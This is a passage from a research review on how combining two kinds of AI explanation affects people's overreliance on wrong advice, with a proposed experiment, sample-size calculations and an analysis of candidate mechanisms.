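Four more experiments had all four conditions: the X-ray experiment of Kayser and colleagues, the Theta experiment with explanations and sources, the tutoring experiment with highlights and rationales, and the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In the table, a negative number means that people resisted wrong advice less often with both kinds of help than the separate effects predict. The intervals are rough. For the used cars, they are based on the same assumed correlation as before. In the other three experiments, everyone worked under every condition, so a person's general level of trust largely cancels out, and the calculation treats answers as independent.

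| Experiment | Kinds of help | Contrast under wrong advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Rationale, saliency map | +6.9 | −2 to 16 |
| Theta | Explanation, sources | −4.1 | −13 to 5 |
| Tutor's praise | Rationale, highlights | 0 | −9 to 9 |
| Used cars | Explanation, separate assessments | +2.9 | −13 to 18 |

None of these four contrasts is distinguishable from zero. The precision-weighted average of all six experiments is also about zero, with an interval from roughly −4 to 5 points. Explanations this different may not share one true effect, and the measures differ slightly, so the average doesn't predict the effect of a particular tool. But it does make it unlikely that combining explanations is generally worse than the sum of their separate effects. The authorship experiment is the exception, and also has the least precise estimate.

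### Why the X-ray experiment might point the other way

Of the six contrasts, the X-ray contrast is the most positive and the authorship contrast the most negative. The gap between them is about 31 points, with an interval from 6 to 57. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain it, even though comparing the two extremes makes a large gap more likely. The experiments differ in at least five ways that might contribute to the gap.

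| | Authorship | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Laypeople | Mostly students and online workers, with reference pictures | Doctors and medical students |
| AI accuracy | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| Answers per item | Two | Two | One |
| Forms combined | Text with text | Photographs with marks on them | Text with image |
| Could the two explanations disagree? | No, because of the agreement filter | Hardly, since one was drawn on the other | Yes |
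| RSR or accuracy contrast | −24.5 | −1.5 | +6.9 |

Doctors know what pneumonia looks like and may notice when a map marks the wrong part of a lung. Few laypeople can tell a good stylistic argument from a bad one. But skill doesn't reliably protect people. In the bird experiment, the explanation styles differed in effect only among the more accurate participants.

The AI's accuracy can't affect these contrasts directly, because they cover only trials with wrong advice. It could affect them by changing people's impression of the AI, but nobody in the three experiments learned after each answer whether the AI had been right.

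The number of answers also seems a poor explanation. People who answer before seeing advice tend to stick with their first choice, which should have made the authorship participants harder to mislead.

The form of the explanations is more promising. Casolin and colleagues suggest that two visual explanations may only give people more to take in, and they contrast this with an earlier study in which a mixture of forms helped. The authorship experiment also combined explanations of the same form, in its case text. Even a single explanation may work better in some forms than in others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students written explanations for two kinds of problem. On questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, students recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors with a language model's explanation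 and 27.5% with its answer alone. On visual puzzles, which asked for the missing picture in a pattern, they recovered from 16.2% with written explanations, the lowest rate for any form of help, though the differences were not significant. The AI models and the quality of the explanations also changed between the two tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of form.

Only the X-ray participants could see two explanations contradict each other. A conflict exposes a problem that neither explanation reveals alone, which could produce a positive contrast. There is little evidence for this, because the X-ray experiment didn't test it and visible conflicts didn't change people's decisions about used cars.

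The three experiments differ in five ways, so no analysis of the existing data can identify the cause. A new experiment would have to deliberately vary the most likely causes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The best task would be authorship identification with rationales and rewrites, since the interaction appeared there. The study would use a two-stage design, and each participant would stay in one group throughout to prevent carry-over.

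The combined condition also contains more text than the others, and a longer display might persuade people whatever it says. Filler text can equalise the length. Five groups would be enough:

| Group | Place for the rationale | Place for the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Filler | Filler |
| Rationale | Rationale | Filler |
| Rewrites | Filler | Rewrites |
| Combined | Rationale | Rewrites |
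| Bare prediction | Empty | Empty |

The filler for a rationale could be a general account of how people analyse style, with the same number of words and no mention of the post. The filler for the rewrites could be two neutral paraphrases that imitate neither candidate. The first four groups would then see equal amounts of text, and their interaction contrast would measure how the content of one explanation changes the effect of the other. Comparing the "neither" group with the group that sees only the prediction would show the effect of merely having extra text to read.

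*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a filler control of this kind in tests on forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks but raised the judges' stated confidence, which the paper attributes to the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were language models, so the result is weak evidence about people, but the control would work just as well with human readers.

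On half of the items, the rationale and the rewrites should support the same author. On the other half they should conflict, with each kind of explanation supporting the AI's answer equally often. The AI must be right equally often on both halves, as it was in the used-car experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* points out that in earlier studies disagreement coincided with worse advice, so their effects could not be separated. Finding natural conflicts would take some searching, since the two judges in the authorship experiment disagreed on only one item in ten, but at that rate the roughly 8,600 available sets of texts should contain several hundred.

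Every group should see the same items, and there should be many of them, because a few unusual posts could create or hide an interaction. In the X-ray experiment, the images differed in difficulty more than the readers differed in skill. Based on the variances that Kayser and colleagues published, if the average reader is right 53% of the time on an image, a reader one standard deviation better would be right 59% of the time, and the average reader would be right 66% of the time on an image one standard deviation easier.

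Those variances probably understate how much people differ in trust. A trusting reader does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. These effects largely cancel out in overall accuracy, but not in an analysis of wrong advice alone.

Before collecting data, the researchers should register one main test, on the trials with wrong advice:

log-odds of a right final answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂W + β₃RW + person + item

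R is 1 if the person sees a rationale and W is 1 if they see rewrites, so β₃ is the interaction contrast in log-odds. The "person" and "item" terms are random effects, which allow some people to be more accurate and some posts to be easier. Ideally, the model would also let the effect of each explanation vary between posts, because some rationales will be more convincing than others. The researchers should also report the contrast in percentage points, since the two scales can give different results.

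The outcome is the final answer rather than RSR because the explanations could also affect first answers. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also recommend attention checks that suit the material. In their study of legal contracts, participants had to read a confidentiality agreement and answer a simple question about it. A similar question about a forum post would identify people who were not reading.

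### How many people it would take

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post on statistics, derives the formula needed here. If N people are divided equally among four cells and their scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of each cell has a variance of 4σ²/N. The contrast adds four such variances, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a true contrast of Δ, that gives

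N = (2.8 × 4σ / Δ)²

A person's score is the share of wrong-advice trials on which they end with the right answer. With five such trials, about half of them ending with the right answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, σ is about 30 percentage points. Detecting a contrast of 10 points would then take about 1,130 people across the four cells. Detecting the published estimate of 24.5 points would take only about 190, but a study planned around that estimate would be too small if the estimate is exaggerated. By the same formula, the original 95 participants were enough to reliably detect an interaction of about 34 points.

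Adding trials reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With k trials and a correlation of ρ, σ² is about 0.25 × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Ten wrong-advice trials instead of five would reduce the requirement from 1,130 people to about 880, and even an unlimited number would leave it above 600, because people would still differ from one another. The extra trials are also useful because, with five agreeing and five conflicting items, 1,130 people would be enough to estimate the contrast separately for each kind and to detect a 10-point difference between the two. The bare-prediction group would bring the total to about 1,400.

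The factor of 16 in the blog post's title applies to an interaction half as large as the average effect. The pattern Bao and colleagues describe, in which harm appears only when both explanations are present, is easier to detect. The interaction is then twice the average effect of each explanation, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting that average effect. A partial interaction takes many more people to detect. Data Colada calculates that if 100 people are enough to find an effect, it takes 800 to show that a second factor removes 70% of it.

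Having each person work in all four cells would require fewer participants. If people differed only in their general level of trust, about 160 of them with five wrong-advice trials per cell would be enough. But people also differ in how they respond to explanations, and carry-over could make the conditions more alike, so the smaller sample would give a less certain answer. A simulation based on pilot data, like the one Kayser and colleagues used to choose their sample size, would give a better figure than any of these formulas.

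### Revealing the prediction before the explanation

In the usual two-stage design, participants see the prediction and the explanation together, so a person who changes their answer may have reacted to either. Cohen and colleagues showed the two separately to each of 27 participants, who answered a visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap.

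| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction improved accuracy, but confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve accuracy. A two-stage study would have shown only that AI help increased both accuracy and confidence.

Cohen and colleagues then looked at 206 trials on which a participant had initially disagreed with the AI. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong on 98 of them, and that participants had the right answer on 33 of those both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the number of right answers fell from 70 to 67 out of 108. The explanation's effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right, but the interval for the interaction's odds ratio runs from 0.37 to 1.86, so a large interaction in either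 direction is still possible.

The same method could improve the authorship experiment. Everyone would answer once after seeing only the AI's prediction and again after seeing their group's explanations. The first answer would show how readily each person follows the AI, and adjusting for it would remove much of the variation between people. If scores before and after the explanations correlated at 0.7, the experiment would need only about half as many participants.

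Because of the extra answer, people have already committed themselves twice by the time they see the explanations, and an explanation that would have swayed them earlier may no longer do so. In ordinary use, the prediction and its explanations usually appear together, and the interaction in the authorship data arose under that condition. The staged version would therefore work best with a separate group of participants, to check whether two explanations can still change a decision people made after seeing the prediction.

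## Why two explanations might mislead more than one

The authorship result suggests that two explanations together can do more harm than their separate effects predict. Researchers have proposed several reasons why seeing both might cause this, mostly in a sentence or two, and no experiment has tested them against each other. But the proposed causes would produce different results, so existing studies already provide evidence against some of them.

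The authorship data give a reason to doubt that two explanations simply make people trust the AI more. People who trust it more should also follow more of its right advice, but the interaction contrast was large for wrong advice and almost zero for right advice. The estimate for right advice is very rough, so the data don't rule out the theory.

### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

Suppose a reader thinks author A and author B are equally likely to have written a post. A clue that is three times as common in A's writing as in B's moves the odds to 3 to 1 for A, a probability of 75%. A second clue of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, but only if the clues are independent, meaning that each author's posts with the first clue are no more likely than that author's other posts to contain the second. If the second clue merely repeats the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, and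 a reader who counts both clues will be 90% sure of answers that are right only 75% of the time.

Readers in the authorship experiment could easily have made this mistake. The rationale and the rewrites drew on nearly the same list of stylistic features, and the agreement filter ensured that both supported the same author. The two AI judges behind the filter also tended to make the same errors. If their errors had been independent, the answers they agreed on would have been right about 72% of the time, given each judge's accuracy. Those answers were right only 63% of the time, slightly less often than the answers of the judge with rewrites alone. In the experiment itself, the judges agreed on every trial and were wrong on half, so their agreement was no evidence that an answer was right.

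Psychologists studied this kind of mistake long before anyone explained an AI's predictions. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky asked about 130 people to predict students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated with each other and those in the other pair were not. The uncorrelated pair is more informative. If each test has a correlation of *r* with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best prediction from both has a correlation with grades of

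R = √(2r² / (1 + ρ))

If two tests each correlate 0.4 with an outcome, their combined correlation with it is 0.57 when the tests are uncorrelated, but only 0.42 when they correlate 0.8 with each other. Participants were still more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair (t = 4.80, p < 0.001).

Kahneman and Tversky explain this by the consistency of the scores. Correlated tests usually give similar scores, and similar scores seem to point clearly to one outcome. In the same way, people predict a B average more confidently from two Bs than from an A and a C. Kahneman and Tversky call this unwarranted confidence the "illusion of validity" and note that it often persists in people who know about it.

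Later experiments on redundant evidence have had mixed results. In some, people were equally confident in a conclusion whether several reports had taken it from a single source or from several independent ones, even right after saying that independent sources deserve more belief. In others, people took the overlap into account. The difference may depend on how obvious the overlap is, and nothing on the screen in the authorship experiment showed that the two explanations had so much in common.

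The evidence from AI advice is also mixed. In the used-car experiment, people who could see that the AI's separate assessments agreed accepted its recommendation more readily than people who saw only the recommendation. But in the tutoring experiment, a single model produced both the rationale and the highlights, and showing both did no more harm than expected from their separate effects.

The experiment proposed earlier would test this cause directly, because the rationale and rewrites would agree on half of the items and conflict on the other half. If the combination did as much harm when the explanations visibly conflicted as when they agreed, the harm could not come from people mistaking agreement for confirmation.

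### Less checking

Bao and colleagues suggest a different cause, which they call "shortcutting". Two explanations may make an answer look so well supported that people stop working through the evidence.

The low workload scores in the combined condition fit this idea, but they can't show that people checked less. Someone who compared the texts carefully and found both explanations clear might also report an easier task.

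Reading times are better evidence. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, people took about five seconds longer per case with one explanation than with the verdict alone. Two explanations should have added about ten seconds, but they added only about six for the tutors and five for the others, a statistically significant shortfall. The doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiment also spent almost no longer on two explanations than on a rationale alone.

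So people seem to read each explanation less closely when they get two, or to skim the second after reading the first. But in neither of these experiments was the combination clearly worse than the separate effects of the two explanations added together. Skimming may do little harm when a close reading wouldn't have revealed the AI's error. It would do more harm in the authorship task if people also stopped rereading the posts.

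Researchers could measure how much people check the original texts by tracking where they look, or by hiding the texts behind a button after the AI's answer appears. If people shown both explanations returned to the texts as often and for as long as everyone else, but still accepted more wrong answers, reduced checking would not be the reason.

### Too much to take in

Information overload would also make people check less, but because they can't keep up rather than because they see no need. People shown too much material may miss the part that reveals an error and fall back on the AI's answer. If they were overloaded, they should also find the task harder, but participants in the authorship experiment reported no increase in mental burden in any condition. This is evidence against overload, although people can miss things without feeling strained.

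Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, mention cognitive overload as one way that explanations can promote overreliance. One study they cite, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, asked participants to estimate the prices of flats with help from a model that used two or eight features and either showed or hid its calculations. People who could see the calculations were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, and the researchers suspected information overload. This is good evidence that showing more can make errors harder to spot, though the study showed people the details of a model rather than two explanations of an answer.

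More information can also fail to help. Collins illustrates this in *Additional information* with a study that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1973. Professional horse-race forecasters chose the 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts they most wanted from a list of 88 about the horses and their races, then predicted which horses would finish in the top five.

More recently, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of explanation in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest came with no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

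To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. If long explanations overloaded people, they should lower this score. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, but the data fit "no difference" about four times better than "some difference". Even without reasons, though, people scored so close to guessing that overload could not have lowered the score much.

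The filler groups in the experiment proposed earlier would show whether the amount of text alone does harm. But readers can dismiss filler at a glance, so a stricter test would show people the two explanations one at a time and let them take as long as they like over each. If they still accepted as many wrong answers, overload would be an unlikely cause.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

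Steyvers and colleagues found that people thought answers with long explanations most likely to be right, followed by answers with short explanations and then answers without reasons. People may have treated a long explanation as a sign that the AI knew the subject. If so, two explanations could impress people more than one, whatever they contain.

But the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. A better test uses an explanation with no content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), borrows this idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people about to use a library copying machine were asked to let someone else go first. When that person had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request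 with no reason, and 94% agreed when the reason was being in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw "placebic" ones, such as a request to enter the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

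| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is striking even in groups this small. The difference in behaviour is less certain, because a gap of four people in ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic explanations also had some content. One included the promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the presence of a reason.

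Other experiments suggest that bad explanations can make people less willing to trust or follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Papenmeier, in a master's thesis on trust in AI classifiers, found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and that good explanations couldn't make people trust a bad classifier. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations raised trust in some earlier studies and lowered it in others. People may accept an explanation until they notice something wrong with it.

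The authorship results don't fit well with the idea that the amount of explanation impressed people. If it had, one explanation should have done some harm and two should have done more. But people who saw only the rewrites, which added two passages to the screen, resisted wrong advice at least as well as people who saw only a prediction. The amount of explanation could therefore account for the harm only if its effect began with the second explanation.

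If filler alone did no harm and the interaction still appeared, neither the presence nor the length of an explanation could account for it.

### A rationale that directs the comparison

The value of rewrites depends on readers comparing the versions themselves. A rationale may interfere with this comparison by directing them to particular features. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain why rewrites looked harmful only when shown with a rationale.

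In the forum example, the new sentence ended with "nobody had put up a sign", and the rewrite in author A's style changed this to "there was no sign". Someone who reads the versions without the rationale might notice the change and wonder whether A really wrote the original. But a reader who has just been told that A uses semicolons and B writes in fragments will probably look for those features instead. A's version has a semicolon and B's has fragments, so the rewrites appear to confirm the rationale, even though the reader has compared the texts only on features that the AI had already counted in A's favour.

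The authorship experiment offers indirect evidence that this could happen. Participants with both explanations named the rewrites as an influence about 30% less often than those with rewrites alone, but named the rationale only about 14% less often than those with the rationale alone. This is consistent with the rationale partly replacing readers' own comparisons, but people may also have found the rationale easier to read and stopped there.

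The other sign comes from research on human advisers. Beauregard describes three experiments in which people estimated an unknown quantity before or after seeing an adviser's estimate. Those who saw the adviser's estimate first were later asked what they would have estimated independently, and even those answers had shifted towards the adviser's. They seemed unaware of the influence, and so took the similarity as support, an "illusion of confirmation". Participants in the authorship experiment chose an author before they saw any advice, so the advice on that trial could not affect their first answers. But they saw the rewrites and the rationale together, so the rationale could have influenced how they read the rewrites.

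Explanations can also have a lasting effect on how people approach a task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which incorrect written explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles, even when they later worked alone.

This cause would be easy to test. Half the participants would first see only the rewrites and say which one had changed the post less, then see the rationale. The other half would see everything at once. If the first group accepted as many wrong answers as the second, the rationale's influence on the comparison could not explain the harm. Asking both groups which rewrite had changed the post less would also show whether the rationale changed how people judged the rewrites.

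### Explanations that disagree

Two explanations could also help people by contradicting each other. Suppose that an AI bases its answers on one clue that points to the right author 75% of the time, and that a second, independent clue is equally reliable. In 100 answers, the clues would agree and conflict about this often:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clues agree | 56 | 6 |
| The clues conflict | 19 | 19 |

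The AI is right 90% of the time when the clues agree but only half the time when they conflict, and the conflicting cases include three quarters of its errors. A reader who saw the conflict would have good reason to check the AI's answer. If the second clue only repeated the first, there would be no conflicts, and all 25 errors would look as well supported as the right answers.

The filter removed six items from the authorship experiment, and all six were conflicts of this useful kind. Showing them would have exposed six of the 26 errors that the judge with rationales made, without casting doubt on any of its right answers.

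It is less clear that people respond to such conflicts. Chen and colleagues write in their tutoring paper that incorrect visual and textual explanations together can create a "double misdirection", and that people are more likely to question the AI when the two conflict. They cite Morrison and colleagues for the first claim, but that paper doesn't use the phrase and its experiment tested neither claim. They give no separate source for the second claim.

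Morrison and colleagues asked 60 people to judge how badly natural disasters had damaged buildings from satellite images taken before and after. For each of four pairs of images, participants gave an answer on their own and then revised it as more help appeared: first a verdict, then marks on the image, then notes on those marks, and finally an overall explanation. The verdicts and explanations supposedly came from an AI, but people in an earlier study had produced them. One of the four verdicts was wrong. The researchers never paired marks with text chosen to contradict them, and nobody saw the text without the marks.

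The experiment shows that a misplaced mark can mislead people. In one case the verdict was right but the mark was in the wrong place, and several participants moved their own marker to match. Text sometimes helped people reject a wrong verdict when it explained what caused the damage, such as a wildfire that had destroyed a building. Accuracy rose sharply once the text appeared, and one participant said that the AI's poor reasoning "convinced me that my initial assessment was correct".

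Even this result is uncertain, because only 15 people saw the causal account of the wrong verdict, all with the same pair of images. That pair showed a wildfire, and people in the earlier study had found the wildfire images the easiest to judge. The other kinds of explanation came with different and harder images. The causal account may have helped because it was easy to see that it didn't fit the images.

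The tutoring paper also cites the earlier bird experiment, which had 136 participants. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later article that describes the experiment in more detail, reports that each participant saw either written explanations or example images, but not both. The experiment therefore can't show how people react when the two conflict.

Other experiments have come closer to testing conflicting explanations. In Casolin and colleagues' bird study, one of the two example photographs contradicted the AI's answer on two of the twelve trials, which is too few for a comparison. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but an inconsistency within one text is easier to spot than a disagreement between a rationale and a pair of rewrites.

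*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a research agenda, proposes that AI systems deliberately present opposing explanations, as the two sides in a court case present evidence to a judge, so that people weigh the arguments instead of treating the AI as an oracle. The fact-checking experiments with arguments for both sides suggest a limit to this approach, because people also relied less on correct verdicts.

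The most direct test so far is the used-car experiment. People who could see that the AI's assessments conflicted made much the same decisions as people who saw only its overall advice. But ignoring the conflicts did them no harm, because the AI was equally accurate with and without them. The idea is worth testing again with an AI whose assessments conflict more often when it is wrong, and with feedback that lets people discover this. If people still accepted as many wrong answers when the explanations disagreed, there would be no point in showing them a second explanation to help them catch errors.
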